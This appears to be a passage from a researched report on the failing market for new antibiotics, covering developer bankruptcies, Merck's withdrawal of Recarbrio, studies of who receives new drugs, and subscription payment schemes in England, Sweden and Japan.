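Paratek was heading the same way. In the third quarter of 2019 it took in $3.1 million in revenue and lost $32.6 million. That December BARDA agreed to buy omadacycline for use against anthrax and to pay for US manufacturing and the studies that the FDA required. The contract was worth $304 million by 2023, which is close to Rex and Outterson's estimate of ten years of post-approval costs. But the FDA had also approved omadacycline for more uses than plazomicin, patients could take it outside hospital, and doctors reportedly prescribed it for an unrelated lung infection. These advantages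 make it hard to know whether the contract alone would have saved a drug like plazomicin, but Paratek would probably not have survived without the contract.

The other five companies on Outterson's list are Entasis, Seres, Iterum, Innoviva and Allecra, which developed its drug with Orchid. Outterson, who was arguing for new public payments, says that every company on the list has gone bankrupt or lost its research investors' money, but gives no outcomes for individual firms. The claim is hard to assess for the newest drugs, such as Innoviva's zoliflodacin, which was approved only in 2025 and has little sales history. Vowst, from Seres, consists of gut bacteria that help prevent a *C. difficile* infection from coming back, so it is weak evidence about the market for ordinary antibiotics.

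Earlier counts vary with what they include. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antibiotic development needs economic incentives* (2021) reports that the companies behind five of the 15 antibiotics approved since 2010 had collapsed. According to Wells and colleagues' summary, *Patient access in fourteen high-income countries to new antibacterials* (Outterson, Orubu and colleagues, 2021) found that every small or medium-sized sponsor of an antibacterial approved since 2010 had gone bankrupt or left the business at a loss. The two findings are compatible because Pew's total includes drugs from large companies and counts only collapses. The second finding is more relevant to an investor deciding whether to back a start-up.

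The failures may also make AI-found antibiotics harder to develop. According to a press report quoted in *the broken market for antibiotics* (2023), six start-ups won approval for new antibiotics after 2017, and about 80% of their 300 scientists had left antibiotic development. An AI model can suggest molecules, but it can't easily replace people who know how to run a trial in intensive care or get a factory approved.

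Ten companies are too few to separate the causes of failure. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States, and every company made its own choices about prices, staff and loans. Achaogen hired a dedicated US sales force for a drug that few patients would need, and accepted loan terms that later let its bank push it into bankruptcy. A more cautious company might have lasted longer, but probably not the seven years Krause thinks a new antibiotic needs. Regulators may also have contributed. Clinical Leader (2020), drawing on an interview with Paratek, lists slow FDA guidance among the reasons large companies left the field.

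There is also no proper control group. Young drug companies often fail whatever they sell, so a fair comparison would follow small companies that launched other hospital drugs in the same years. Early sales of other short-course hospital drugs were barely better than those of antimicrobials, which suggests that some of those companies would have struggled too.

### Merck and Recarbrio

A large company can pay for a slow launch with profits from its other products. But in September 2026, Merck said it would stop making and marketing the antibiotic Recarbrio for the US, according to CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market*. Recarbrio combines the carbapenem imipenem with relebactam, which blocks some of the enzymes that bacteria use to destroy carbapenems. The FDA approved it in 2019 for urinary and abdominal infections in adults who had no other treatment options, then for hospital-acquired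 pneumonia in 2020 and for children in 2025.

Merck said it decided to stop selling Recarbrio after a review of its products, and that the decision had nothing to do with safety or quality. The company was large enough to keep the drug on sale but had no strong reason to do so. Recarbrio may have been losing money, or it may have made a small profit when Merck could earn more by using its staff and factories for other products.

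Antibiotics often leave the market. Outterson (2019) found that 26 of the 61 antibiotics US regulators approved between 1980 and 2009 had been withdrawn or discontinued. Merck's case is unusual because the company had finished so much of the required work. Henry Skinner of the AMR Action Fund pointed out that Merck had completed the long and expensive studies needed to treat children weighing as little as two kilograms. A 2025 study that Skinner cited found that small and medium-sized companies had completed only 10% of their required studies in children.

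Merck has announced the withdrawal only for the US, and shortly before, the drug was gaining uses in Europe. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (post authorisation) Recarbrio* (2025) reports that its expert committee backed a wider approval in December 2025. The G-BA (2026), which assesses the benefit of new medicines in Germany, published a decision on the drug's use in children in August 2026. The US payment system may therefore have contributed to the withdrawal, but the European decisions are only weak evidence of this because companies begin such applications long before the decisions are made.

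Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician at Johns Hopkins, called the gap Recarbrio leaves "immediate but narrow". Doctors still have three other new drugs for the type of CRE it was designed to treat. Adalja expects the loss to matter most for infections with highly resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, for which Recarbrio was one of a few preferred drugs. Brad Spellberg said, "This drug was never going to be used." He thought it offered no meaningful advantage over several drugs already on sale.

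### Low value or market failure

Spellberg's explanation could apply to much of the group. Wells and colleagues report that some observers likewise saw plazomicin's failure as the market responding properly to a drug that had not shown enough advantage over existing ones. Darrow and Powers (2025) argue similarly in *Antimicrobial Resistance* that doctors rarely use new antibiotics because few patients have infections that resist every older drug, and because developers have not shown that the new drugs improve patients' outcomes. They note that US regulators have approved more than a dozen drugs for MRSA infections, but the death rate from those infections has not fallen.

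Even some people who think the market is broken are unimpressed by the drugs. *Antibacterial Drug Development*, a 2020 paper that calls for a new approach to the field, describes plazomicin, eravacycline and omadacycline as marginally improved versions of old drugs. It says that lefamulin, though from a class new to human use, was too similar in practice to cheap generics. The criticism of omadacycline, whose maker survived, suggests that a company's survival doesn't prove its drug is valuable.

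Wells and colleagues question whether all these antibiotics can be bad drugs. They note that WHO put plazomicin on its list of reserve antibiotics for resistant infections. But they call it the wrong drug in the wrong place at the wrong time, because US doctors dislike aminoglycosides and severe resistance is still fairly rare in the United States. Rex and Outterson accept that description but think the failure of so many other drugs shows a deeper problem.

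Three drugs active against CRE cost about the same and were sold under the same US payment system, so comparing their sales helps to tell the explanations apart.

| Drug | US approval | Price per day in 2019 | Early sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceftazidime-avibactam | 2015 | $1,076 | $35.8 million in 2015 |
| Meropenem-vaborbactam | August 2017 | $990 | $7.4 million in 2018 |
| Plazomicin | June 2018 | $945 | $0.8 million from July to December 2018 |

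*Antibiotics—From There to Where?* gives the 2015 figure, and One Health Trust's *New antibiotics are urgently needed but economics stand in the way* (2022) gives the one for meropenem-vaborbactam. The figures cover periods of different lengths, and a large company backed ceftazidime-avibactam. Still, the payment system can't explain why the first drug sold so much more than the third. The most likely reason is that each new drug added less to the treatments doctors already had. By the time plazomicin arrived, they had two alternatives from a class they preferred.

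This suggests that faster discovery could help a company commercially. Achaogen began in 2004 and started testing plazomicin in people in 2009. If AI had shortened those five years to one and the trials had gone equally well, plazomicin might have been approved in 2014, before either rival. But the advantage comes from being ahead of competitors, and if they all use similar models, they will all reach the market sooner and in much the same order.

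Being first would not have made plazomicin a good investment either. Wells and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole US market for new CRE drugs was worth $289 million a year. One company could do well with that market to itself, but an equal split among five drugs would give each $58 million a year. Post-approval costs of $35 million a year would leave $23 million. At a 10% discount rate, ten years of that income would be worth about $141 million at approval, less than half of the $300 million that plazomicin reportedly cost to develop.

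Competition of this kind can waste money even when the first drug is very valuable. As an invented example, suppose an antibiotic costs $35 million a year to keep on sale. If 500 patients a year have an infection that nothing else can treat, and the drug saves one in five of them, it saves 100 lives at $350,000 each. If rival drugs can treat all but 25 of those patients, it saves five lives at $7 million each. The value of another antibiotic therefore depends much less on the total number of resistant infections than on how many patients existing drugs can't help, and on the chance that this number will grow as resistance spreads.

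Darrow and Powers are right that developers have little proof of added benefit. But the lack of proof is weaker evidence of low value than it looks, because the patients most likely to benefit are hard to enrol in trials. Achaogen tried to show added benefit in a trial and found only 39 patients. A drug could help such patients a great deal even if no affordable trial could show it.

The low value of some new antibiotics may also result partly from market failure. *Antibacterial Drug Development* suggests that investors may avoid innovative projects because they expect commercial failure. Modifying an old drug is cheaper and less risky, so a field with poor returns will tend to produce modified drugs, which hospitals will have good reason not to buy. Better payment might improve future antibiotics even if it would have been wasted on some existing ones.

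Several kinds of evidence could separate the explanations for a particular drug:

| Evidence | If the drug adds little | If it is valuable but earns too little |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in patients with resistant infections | Results match those of other new drugs | More patients survive or recover |
| Hospitals start to receive separate payment for it | Patients fare no better, even if use rises | More patients who need it receive it and recover |
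| The owner withdraws it | Patients do as well on other drugs | Some patients do worse |
| It goes on sale where resistance is common | Doctors still prefer other drugs | Doctors use it where hospitals can afford it |

To judge whether an antibiotic helps patients, researchers need to know which patients received it, what else could have treated them and whether they recovered. Sales data alone are not enough, because a hospital that earns more from an expensive drug may overuse it, and doctors may keep a useful drug in reserve for years.

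Researchers could use Recarbrio's withdrawal to collect the third kind of evidence. If Adalja is right, some US patients with highly resistant *Pseudomonas* will now do worse, while Spellberg's view implies little change. There may be too few patients to show a difference unless many hospitals pool their records. Plazomicin's launch in India could provide the fourth kind of evidence, because CRE is more common there.

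The FDA approved Zaynich, a combination of cefepime and zidebactam, for complicated urinary tract infections in May 2026 after it outperformed meropenem in a trial, according to Medical Daily's *A New Antibiotic That Defeats Superbugs Just Received FDA Approval* (2026). Most new antibiotics have only non-inferiority trials to support them. If Zaynich still sells poorly after two or three years, a lack of proven benefit will look less convincing as the main explanation for new antibiotics' low sales.

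The importance of the trial's superiority finding depends on which outcome improved. Darrow and Powers cite a review of antibiotics approved between 2016 and 2019 in which three trials had found a new drug superior, but the differences came from urine cultures and patients did not fare better. A hospital pharmacist might reasonably refuse to pay more for a drug with only that advantage. A comparison with meropenem also doesn't show whether Zaynich is better than the other new drugs for infections that meropenem can't treat.

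## Studies of who receives new antibiotics

Studies of hospital records, product launches and medicine sales suggest that many patients who need a new antibiotic go without one, because of problems that differ between countries and that another new drug often wouldn't solve. These studies are better evidence than sales figures alone, which show that hospitals buy few new antibiotics but not whether patients who needed one went without.

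### Highly resistant infections in US hospitals

*Assessing Clinician Utilization of Next-Generation Antibiotics Against Resistant Gram-Negative Infections* (2024), a study by Sameer Kadri's group at the US National Institutes of Health, covers the use of seven Gram-negative antibiotics, approved in the US between 2014 and 2019, at 619 American hospitals from 2016 to mid-2021. The group found 2,631 infections that resisted every first-line antibiotic, in 0.7% of hospital stays with a Gram-negative infection. Doctors treated 1,091 of these infections (41.5%) with only older drugs. In about four fifths of those 1,091 cases, they used drugs such as colistin, which doctors normally avoid if they have something safer or more effective.

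Some of this restraint looks deliberate. Doctors were more likely to choose a newer drug for patients with bloodstream infections or chronic diseases, and less likely to for patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. They also used the newer drugs more where laboratories could test them against the patient's bacteria. NIH's *Doctors underutilize next-gen antibiotics to fight resistant infections in U.S. hospitals* (2024) adds that the newer drugs can cost about six times as much as the older ones, and that staff at many small rural hospitals were reluctant to adopt them. These associations don't show how much each factor matters. For instance, a hospital that often uses a drug has more reason to set up the test for it, so testing may partly result from use.

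Whether patients received a newer drug depended heavily on the species of bacterium. In an early version of the study, *Why has Utilization of Novel Gram-negative Antibiotics been Sluggish in U.S. Hospitals?*, Strich, Mishuk and colleagues (2023) report that 70% of patients with highly resistant *Acinetobacter baumannii* received only older drugs. Subtracting these patients from the total leaves about 37% among patients with other bacteria. Most of the seven newer drugs work poorly against *Acinetobacter*, so this part of the gap does come from a lack of good molecules.

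Later records suggest that practice has changed. In *New Kids on the Block*, Harris, Goodman and colleagues (2025) counted prescriptions at 832 US hospitals between mid-2022 and mid-2023. Doctors prescribed a newer Gram-negative antibiotic in 9,768 admissions and colistin in 570. But the newer drugs were used in 0.25% of admissions that involved any antibiotic. Ten hospitals accounted for a quarter of the use, and 294 used none. Doctors prescribed Merck's Recarbrio in fewer than 100 admissions.

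A hospital that used no new antibiotics may have had no patient who needed one. *DTR gram negative infections* (John Rex and Dane, 2026) describes another NIH study, which found 5,065 highly resistant infections at 471 US hospitals between 2016 and August 2023. That is an average of between one and two per hospital per year, so many small hospitals would see none in a typical year.

Better prescribing would not make most of these drugs profitable. If doctors had used a newer drug in all 2,631 cases that Kadri's group found, instead of 1,540, use in these patients would have been 71% higher. Recent antibiotics have median sales of about $16 million a year in the first country where they launch. Raising that by 71% gives about $28 million, still less than the roughly $35 million a year it costs to keep an antibiotic on the market. The real increase in sales would probably be smaller, because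 hospitals also use the newer drugs for less resistant infections.

### Why survival has not improved

In their study of 471 hospitals, Morgan Walker and colleagues also examined whether death rates fell as the newer drugs spread. The share of hospitals using at least one of the drugs rose from 12% in 2016–18 to 63% in 2021–23, but the estimated death rate stayed at about 25% for *Acinetobacter* infections and 20% for infections with the other two groups of bacteria studied.

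The newer drugs seem mainly to have replaced older drugs that were also active against these infections. CIDRAP's *Use of newer antibiotics for challenging infections is rising* reports that the share of patients who started on a newer drug rose from 4% to 15%, while the share who started on one of the older drugs fell from 29% to 13%, so the combined share fell from 33% to 28%. Over the whole period, 77% of patients started on an antibiotic that was inactive against their bacteria or that the bacteria resisted in laboratory tests.

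The flat death rate is weak evidence that the drugs don't work, because even a large benefit would be hard to see in these figures. If starting on a newer drug cut a patient's risk of death from 20% to 10%, giving it to an extra 11% of patients would lower the overall death rate by only 1.1 percentage points, which a study of about 5,000 patients could easily miss.

A randomised trial would also have difficulty showing a fall in deaths, because it would need so many patients. Rex and Dane calculate that detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 1,250 patients in each group. Rex works for a drug developer and so has an interest in defending smaller, non-inferiority trials, but the standard formula gives nearly the same number.

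Slow diagnosis explains much of the poor initial treatment. Standard tests take an average of 92 hours to identify one of these infections, according to a figure cited by Walker and colleagues, so doctors have to guess at first. Faster tests exist, but they mostly detect a few enzymes that destroy antibiotics, and many highly resistant bacteria survive by other means.

Laboratories have also been slow to offer tests for the newer drugs. Lee, Kim and Bradley's 2021 survey, *Access to Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing for Novel Gram-Negative Antibiotics*, received 50 responses and found that only 13 of 37 in-house hospital laboratories tested for cefiderocol, one of the newer drugs. This has improved, and 71% of the hospitals in Walker's study reported testing for at least one newer drug by 2021–23. But some tests may be unreliable. *Evaluation of the VITEK 2 AST-N439 card for susceptibility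 testing* found that an automated test performed poorly for several newer drug combinations.

Walker and colleagues suggest that software could identify patients likely to have a resistant infection, so that doctors could start the right drug before the test results arrive. This could be a valuable use of AI, but it is difficult because these infections are rare. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of highly resistant infections and correctly clears 90% of the others. Among 10,000 patients with Gram-negative infections, about 70 would have a highly resistant one. The model would flag 63 of them, along with 993 patients who didn't need a newer drug. Giving a newer drug to everyone flagged would help some patients but cost a lot and encourage resistance. In a high-risk group where one patient in ten had such an infection, the same model would raise only one false alarm for each correct one.

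### Rich countries without the drugs

Most new antibiotics are at least on sale in the United States. Outterson and colleagues identified 18 antibacterials that regulators in the US, Europe, Canada or Japan first approved between 2010 and 2019, and checked how many were on sale in 14 rich countries by the end of 2020.

| Country | Drugs on sale, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| United States | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 11 |
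| Sweden | 10 |
| France | 8 |
| Germany, Italy, Norway, Spain | 7 each |
| Greece, Romania | 6 each |
| Croatia, Denmark, Japan | 5 each |
| Canada | 2 |

The European Medicines Agency had approved 14 of the 18 drugs, but only seven were on sale in Germany, so regulators were not the main obstacle in Europe. Canada had approved five, and two were on sale there. Outterson and colleagues conclude that companies stayed away mainly because they expected to earn too little. In many European countries, a drug with only non-inferiority evidence automatically gets the same price as the drug it was compared with, which is usually an old generic.

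The survey found no link between a country's level of resistance and how long it waited for new drugs. Innovative drugs also arrived no sooner than others, and Outterson and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that new antibiotics sell poorly because they offer little benefit. But the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, because only five of the drugs counted as innovative and only four of those were on sale in more than one country.

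A new antibiotic can be slow to reach patients even in the country where it was developed. The Japanese company Shionogi helped discover cefiderocol, which won US approval in 2019. The drug went on sale in Japan only in late 2023, according to *The Current Landscape of Antibiotic Use and Antimicrobial Resistance in Japan*.

Counting launches somewhat overstates the harm to patients. Some countries let doctors obtain unregistered drugs. *Do policies that allow access to unregistered antimicrobials address the unmet need?* (Hillock, Cheng and Bowskill, 2025) examines this practice in Australia. A country with little antibiotic resistance may also manage without some of the 18 drugs. But obtaining an unregistered drug takes time, and the patients who need one often can't wait long.

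### The treatment gap in poorer countries

Mishra, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated undertreatment of carbapenem-resistant Gram-negative bacterial infections*, estimated how many patients in eight low- and middle-income countries could have received a suitable drug in 2019. Nobody had counted the infections, so the team worked backwards from estimated deaths:

infections = deaths ÷ share of infected patients who die.

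The team started with Naghavi and colleagues' estimates of deaths from carbapenem-resistant infections and subtracted some deaths from infections that other antibiotics could have treated, which left 478,790. They assumed that 32% of infected patients die, which gives about 1.5 million infections. They then divided the amount of each suitable antibiotic sold by the amount in one course and got a total of 103,647 courses, enough for 6.9% of the patients.

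Coverage ranged from 0.2% in Kenya, where the estimate was 39 courses, to 14.9% in Mexico and Egypt. It was 0.4% in Brazil and 7.8% in India. For a given number of infections, the overall figure is closer to an upper limit on the share of patients who were properly treated, although it is often read as the share itself. It rests on the assumptions that every course went to a patient with one of these infections and that nobody needed two drugs.

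The number of infections is much less certain. The 32% death rate comes mostly from treated patients in richer countries, and untreated patients probably die more often. When the team raised the death rate to 60% and used the low end of the range for deaths, coverage rose to 14.2%. Allowing for more unrecorded sales brought coverage to 16.4%.

The estimated deaths outnumber the courses sold by more than four to one, so no assumption about the death rate could close the gap. Even if every infected patient had died, there would have been enough medicine for only 22% of them. The finding could still be badly wrong if the death estimates are badly wrong, and those rely on modelling in places where hospitals collect little data. But the gap is so large that fairly big errors probably wouldn't close it. The study was funded by GARDP, which works to supply antibiotics in poorer countries.

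Two older drugs, tigecycline and colistin, made up 83% of the courses sold, while the newer drug ceftazidime-avibactam accounted for only 865 courses, or 0.8%. The study found no sales of meropenem-vaborbactam, another newer drug, in any of the eight countries. Patients were therefore going without older drugs as well as newer ones.

### Separating the causes

In many poor countries, the first obstacle is that nobody has registered the drug. Klemperer, Rafiqi and McDonnell (2024), in *The Broken Wheel of Access for Antimicrobials*, cite a 2021 assessment of 17 patented antimicrobials in 102 low- and middle-income countries, which found that companies had applied to register only six of the drugs in ten or more of those countries. Each country may require different documents and fees, and one person in the industry said that recovering the cost of a launch in sub-Saharan Africa takes at least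 ten years. The Access to Medicine Foundation found in its 2026 benchmark that only two of the companies it assessed had detailed plans covering availability, price and supply in poorer countries.

Registering a drug achieves little if hospitals can't afford it. But price can't explain the whole gap, since hospitals in the eight countries also bought far too little of the older drugs, some of them generic. Many patients never reach a hospital that could treat them, and many hospitals can't tell which patients need a last-resort antibiotic. *A multicenter point-prevalence survey of antibiotic utilization patterns in Ethiopia* describes a critical lack of diagnostic tests and heavy use of broad-spectrum antibiotics without laboratory evidence. Patients there can therefore receive too many antibiotics without getting the one they need.

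Harris and colleagues note that evidence favouring ceftazidime-avibactam over colistin and similar drugs had existed for nearly a decade before American practice caught up. Habit probably explains some of that delay, but it's hard to say how much because testing also improved during those years.

Good stewardship should keep total use of a new antibiotic low, because doctors save the drug when an older, safe one will do. It fails when a patient whose infection resists all the safe older drugs has to wait for the new one. ContagionLive (2026) quotes a warning from two specialists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that doctors who reserve these drugs may be "inadvertently delaying appropriate empirical therapy for patients at high risk". Walker thinks restrictions matter less than slow tests. The evidence mostly supports that view for first treatment, but slow tests can't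 explain why so many patients in the 2024 study received only older drugs throughout their treatment.

Companies sometimes cite stewardship as a reason not to sell in poorer countries, because misuse there could breed resistance that spreads to their main markets. WHO experts told Klemperer and colleagues that this concern was valid. But two of the five people the team interviewed in depth, neither from a drug company, suspected it was partly an excuse.

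### The "empty pipeline"

Some historians of medicine think that the way people talk about antibiotics has made these gaps worse. Since the 1990s, scientists, companies and officials have warned of an "empty pipeline" that new molecules must fill. The historians argue that these warnings led people to treat resistance as a problem of invention, so public and charitable money went to drug development and left less for vaccines, diagnostic tests and infection control. They add that the idea spread mainly through authors in rich countries, while much of the world still lacked existing antibiotics.

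Klemperer and colleagues report that political interest in resistance tends to bring money for research or surveillance instead of the health services a country needs to use new drugs well. But it is hard to show that one kind of spending displaced another, because a government that cut its antibiotic grants might not have spent the savings on diagnostics. Private investors put little into antibacterial companies, which received about $150 million of the $26 billion that went into venture-backed biotechnology in 2024, or 0.6%, according to Henry Skinner in CIDRAP's *We must address the market challenges behind microbiome-sparing antibiotics*.

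Defenders of new drug development reply that resistance will make today's drugs ineffective however well countries distribute them. Outterson and colleagues compare a new antibiotic to a fire extinguisher, which is worth having before there is a fire. Development takes about ten years, so a company that waits until the old drugs fail will have started too late. Rex and Dane add that non-inferiority trials let developers test a replacement while the old drug still works.

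This is a good reason to keep developing antibiotics, but it doesn't show how much to spend on them. Vaccines and infection control prevent infections, so existing drugs last longer and fewer replacements are needed. A reserve drug protects only the places that can get it. The critics seem right about priorities for the next couple of decades, especially in poorer countries. Naghavi and colleagues' projections, in which better care averts far more deaths than new drugs do, support that view. The case for new molecules is stronger over a longer period, and for bacteria that existing drugs already treat badly.

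### What another molecule would add

In the eight countries that Mishra and colleagues studied, about seven in every 100 infected patients could have received a suitable drug. Suppose, hypothetically, that treatment lowers a patient's risk of death by 15 percentage points. Treating those seven patients would save about one life. If AI found a drug that lowered the risk by twice as much, giving it to the same seven would save about one more. Giving the existing drug to 50 of the 100 patients instead of seven would save about six more.

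AI-designed molecules could help more where doctors can get the existing drugs but those drugs work poorly. Resistant *Acinetobacter* is the clearest case in the US records, and abaucin, one of the first antibiotics found with AI, attacks that bacterium. Hospitals would still need a quick way to recognise the infection.

Researchers could also use AI to look for drugs that are easier to deliver. One person interviewed by Klemperer and colleagues said that cefiderocol's unusual manufacturing process has slowed its introduction in poorer countries. Many newer antibiotics have to be given intravenously, and some need refrigeration. A cheap, stable tablet that was only as effective as an existing injection might reach many more patients, although a company would still have to register it and hospitals would need to know when to use it.

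## Subscription payments and their effect on drug development

England began paying for two antibiotics by subscription in July 2022, with a yearly fee that doesn't depend on how many patients hospitals treat with them. The contracts seem to work for buying access to existing drugs. Nobody has yet shown that they lead companies to develop new ones, and England alone is probably too small a market to have that effect.

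### The English pilot

The UK government promised in 2019 to test a payment that didn't depend on sales. NHS England offered one contract for a new antibiotic and one for an existing antibiotic. According to NHS England's *Provision of an Existing Antimicrobial to the NHS in England* (2022), the existing drug needed a European licence, a UK launch between 2017 and 2019, and activity against at least one bacterium on WHO's priority list. NHS England received two bids and chose Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam. For the new drug, it chose Shionogi's cefiderocol, which binds to iron and enters bacteria through the channels they use to absorb it.

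NICE, the agency that judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, then estimated each drug's value in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less. NICE usually uses clinical trials to estimate how many QALYs a treatment adds, but that would have made these drugs look almost worthless because they were tested in non-inferiority trials, which mostly enrol patients whom the old drug can also cure.

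Economists at the universities of Sheffield and York therefore estimated the gain indirectly. They identified the infections in which each drug would help most, such as those caused by bacteria with particular resistance enzymes. They used laboratory tests to estimate how often each drug would work against those bacteria, and earlier studies of patients to estimate how much a working drug improves survival. They then multiplied the gain per patient by the number of such patients England might have over 20 years, under several assumptions about how fast resistance would spread.

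This calculation leaves out benefits to everyone else, such as fewer infections passed on and safer surgery, so NICE's committee also considered those. Using several drugs slows the spread of resistance to each, and a reserve drug is a kind of insurance. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an outbreak that only this drug can treat, and the drug would save 1,000 lives if the outbreak happened. Having it ready would save 100 lives on average, even though the outbreak will probably never happen.

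The committee had little data on these wider benefits and relied partly on judgement. It put the total gain at about 8,880 QALYs for ceftazidime-avibactam and 16,200 for cefiderocol. At £20,000 per QALY, the drugs were worth about £178 million and £324 million. But NHS England had capped the fee at £10 million a year for ten years, the figure in Chemistry World's *UK takes subscription approach for new antibiotics*. In effect, the most it would pay for a drug was

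total fee = the smaller of £100 million and (QALYs × £20,000).

Any estimate above 5,000 QALYs led to the same fee, so the modelling had limited influence on the price, though it helped to show that the fee was reasonable. Over 20 years, 5,000 QALYs is 250 a year. If each survivor gained five years of full health, a drug would need to save about 50 lives a year to be worth the fee, or fewer if the insurance value is large. That is plausible in a country with an estimated 2,318 deaths a year among people with resistant Gram-negative bloodstream infections, but other drugs could have treated many of those patients.

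NICE published its guidance in April 2022, and the contracts began that July, according to NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK*. Pfizer's contract ran for three years at first, with possible extensions of up to seven. NHS England keeps the exact price secret but says it is close to the advertised £100 million.

### The permanent scheme

The permanent scheme replaces the economic models with a scorecard. NICE convenes a panel that scores each drug out of 100 on each of 17 criteria, which cover its effectiveness, the need for it, its pharmacology and its benefits to the health system. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Everything you need to know about the NHS antibiotic subscription model* reports that activity against WHO's priority bacteria has the largest weight, at 12.2% of the overall score, and stability and storage the smallest, at 2.7%. The overall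 score puts the drug in one of four bands, for which England pays £5 million, £10 million, £15 million or £20 million a year. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland pay separate, much smaller fees.

A scorecard is quicker to use than a model, and a developer can estimate its own score years ahead. But the fee is no longer based on an estimate of health gained, and a drug that just reaches a higher band earns £5 million a year more than a nearly identical drug that just misses it. Over the longest possible contract, the difference is £80 million.

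Hospitals still buy the drugs through normal distributors at a nationally agreed price, even though the developer receives a fixed fee. Hospitals would be tempted to overuse a free drug, so NHS England wants a price that discourages waste without discouraging proper use. In 2016, by contrast, Australia agreed to pay AUD$1.2 billion for five years of unlimited hepatitis C treatment. Those drugs cure a chronic infection, so the government wanted doctors to treat as many patients as possible. Researchers later estimated that the country was on track to prevent 8,500 deaths by 2030. That success is weak evidence of whether a fixed fee works for a drug that doctors should seldom use.

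NHS England consulted on the design of its subscription scheme in 2023 and received 49 responses, mostly from people with a professional interest. *Antimicrobial products subscription model* reports that 95.5% of respondents supported the scheme's purpose, though many had doubts about the details. Some thought the scoring would disadvantage drugs that target only one or two species, unless the need for them was high. This could affect AI-found drugs such as abaucin, though abaucin might still score well because its target, resistant *Acinetobacter*, is so hard to treat.

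Others objected to the evidence the panel wants. The highest marks for effectiveness require trials in patients with resistant infections, and respondents said there are too few such patients for a conclusive result. Achaogen failed to enrol enough of them, which supports this objection. But if the panel accepts weaker evidence, the NHS may pay breakthrough prices for drugs no better than the ones it already has.

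A fixed fee also moves some risk to the developer. Several respondents pointed out that if an outbreak caused a sudden jump in demand, supplying the drug could cost more than the contract paid. The health service would be relying on a company that might not be able to afford to meet that demand. Small firms would also have to pay for months of stock that might expire before anyone needed it.

The length of the contracts may be the biggest problem for investors. The first term is three years, and NHS England can extend the contract to a maximum of 16 years, or until the drug's exclusivity ends if that comes first. At a discount rate of 10%, three years of fees are worth about a third as much as 16 years of fees. An investor who counts only the guaranteed income will therefore value a £20 million annual fee only slightly more than a £6 million annual fee guaranteed for all 16 years.

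### Why the contracts are late

NHS England's August 2024 tender notice, *Provision of antimicrobials to the NHS in England* (2024), estimated the scheme's value at £1.9 billion and gave a start date of 1 April 2026. That amount would cover about six drugs in the top band for the full 16 years. In September 2025 the government still expected to offer contracts in spring 2026, according to its *UK 2024 to 2029 antimicrobial resistance national action plan* (2025). The contracts are now due to start in 2027, according to the government's progress report of 4 December, as reported in Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (2026).

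The delay seems to come from the scoring. In *Antimicrobials*, a written answer to Parliament in June, health minister Hodgson (2026) said that NICE's panel had not finished assessing the drugs, and expected awards in November and contracts from early 2027. Hodgson did not say why the work was taking longer than planned. NHS England has since paid NICE for further work, which includes the final evaluations, advice on the next tender and a "lessons learned document", according to Stotles' copy of the procurement notice, *Evaluation of antibiotic products for antimicrobial subscription model scheme*.

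Some developers will permanently lose income because of the delay. The contract ends when a drug's exclusivity does, and the exclusivity keeps running while the panel deliberates. If a drug had ten years of exclusivity left in April 2026, a one-year delay removes one of its ten possible payments.

### What one country's fee can buy

Evans and colleagues estimated that a new antibiotic needs $260 million a year for ten years to attract investors. England's top fee is a tenth of that, $26 million (at $1.30 to the pound), but no single country of its size would be expected to pay the whole amount. England produces roughly 6% of the combined output of the G7, the group of seven large rich economies, so the last column of the table scales up its fees to show what the whole group would pay at the same rate.

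| Band | English fee per year | Fee in dollars | Yearly total if the whole G7 paid at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | £20 million | $26 million | $433 million |
| Critical | £15 million | $19.5 million | $325 million |
| Priority | £10 million | $13 million | $217 million |
| Important | £5 million | $6.5 million | $108 million |

The upper two bands would pass $260 million, and the lower two would not. This agrees with a 2023 OHE analysis, quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal, which concluded that the lower two bands would not stimulate further research. The pilot's £10 million cap was also too low by this standard, because England's share would be about £12 million a year.

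The totals depend heavily on the United States, which accounts for nearly 60% of G7 output. If every other member matched England's top fee and the US paid nothing extra, the developer would get about $180 million a year, plus its US sales, which are small for most new antibiotics.

The English fee on its own does more for drugs near the end of development. The top band would cover about three quarters of the $35 million a year that it costs to keep an antibiotic on sale. For a company starting preclinical work today, the same fee is about ten years away and depends on a project with perhaps one chance in 20. If the fee lasted ten years, its value today would be

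$26 million × 6.14 ÷ 1.10¹⁰ ÷ 20 ≈ $3 million.

Few companies will start an antibiotic project for $3 million. If the whole G7 paid at that rate, the total would be about $51 million, which might be enough.

### Sweden and Japan

Sweden started a much smaller scheme in 2020. Its Public Health Agency guaranteed companies SEK 4 million (about $400,000) a year for each of five antibiotics, including cefiderocol and Merck's Recarbrio. Regional health authorities bought the drugs as usual, and if sales fell short of the guarantee, the national government paid the difference. In return, the companies had to keep stock in Sweden and deliver it quickly.

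Swedish officials wanted the payments to secure reliable access and did not expect them to finance research. By the end of 2020, more of the new antibacterials that Outterson and colleagues tracked were on sale in Sweden than in Norway or Denmark. The guarantee may explain part of that lead, although Sweden could already have been ahead. The scheme is a cheap solution to a real problem, since companies would otherwise earn almost nothing from launching in a small country with little antibiotic resistance.

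A revenue guarantee only partly separates income from use. If a company expects sales well below the guarantee, it gains nothing by selling a little more. Once sales pass the guarantee, it earns more from every extra dose, just as it would without the scheme. This matters little in Sweden, where few patients need these drugs, but a country with a lot of resistance would need a higher guarantee to weaken the incentive to market them by the same amount.

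Japan's health ministry began a similar pilot in 2023 with a budget of ¥1.1 billion, or about $7 million, and chose cefiderocol. The ministry makes up part of the income that Shionogi loses by limiting the drug's use. Shionogi launched cefiderocol in Japan the same year, after a delay, so the payment may have helped, but the company would probably have launched its own drug at home eventually.

All three countries have therefore supported the same antibiotic, cefiderocol. Their payments add up to at most about $20 million a year, or 8% of what Evans and colleagues think a developer needs. A company planning a new antibiotic can't assume even this much will be available, because two of the schemes began as short pilots and England has since changed its rules.

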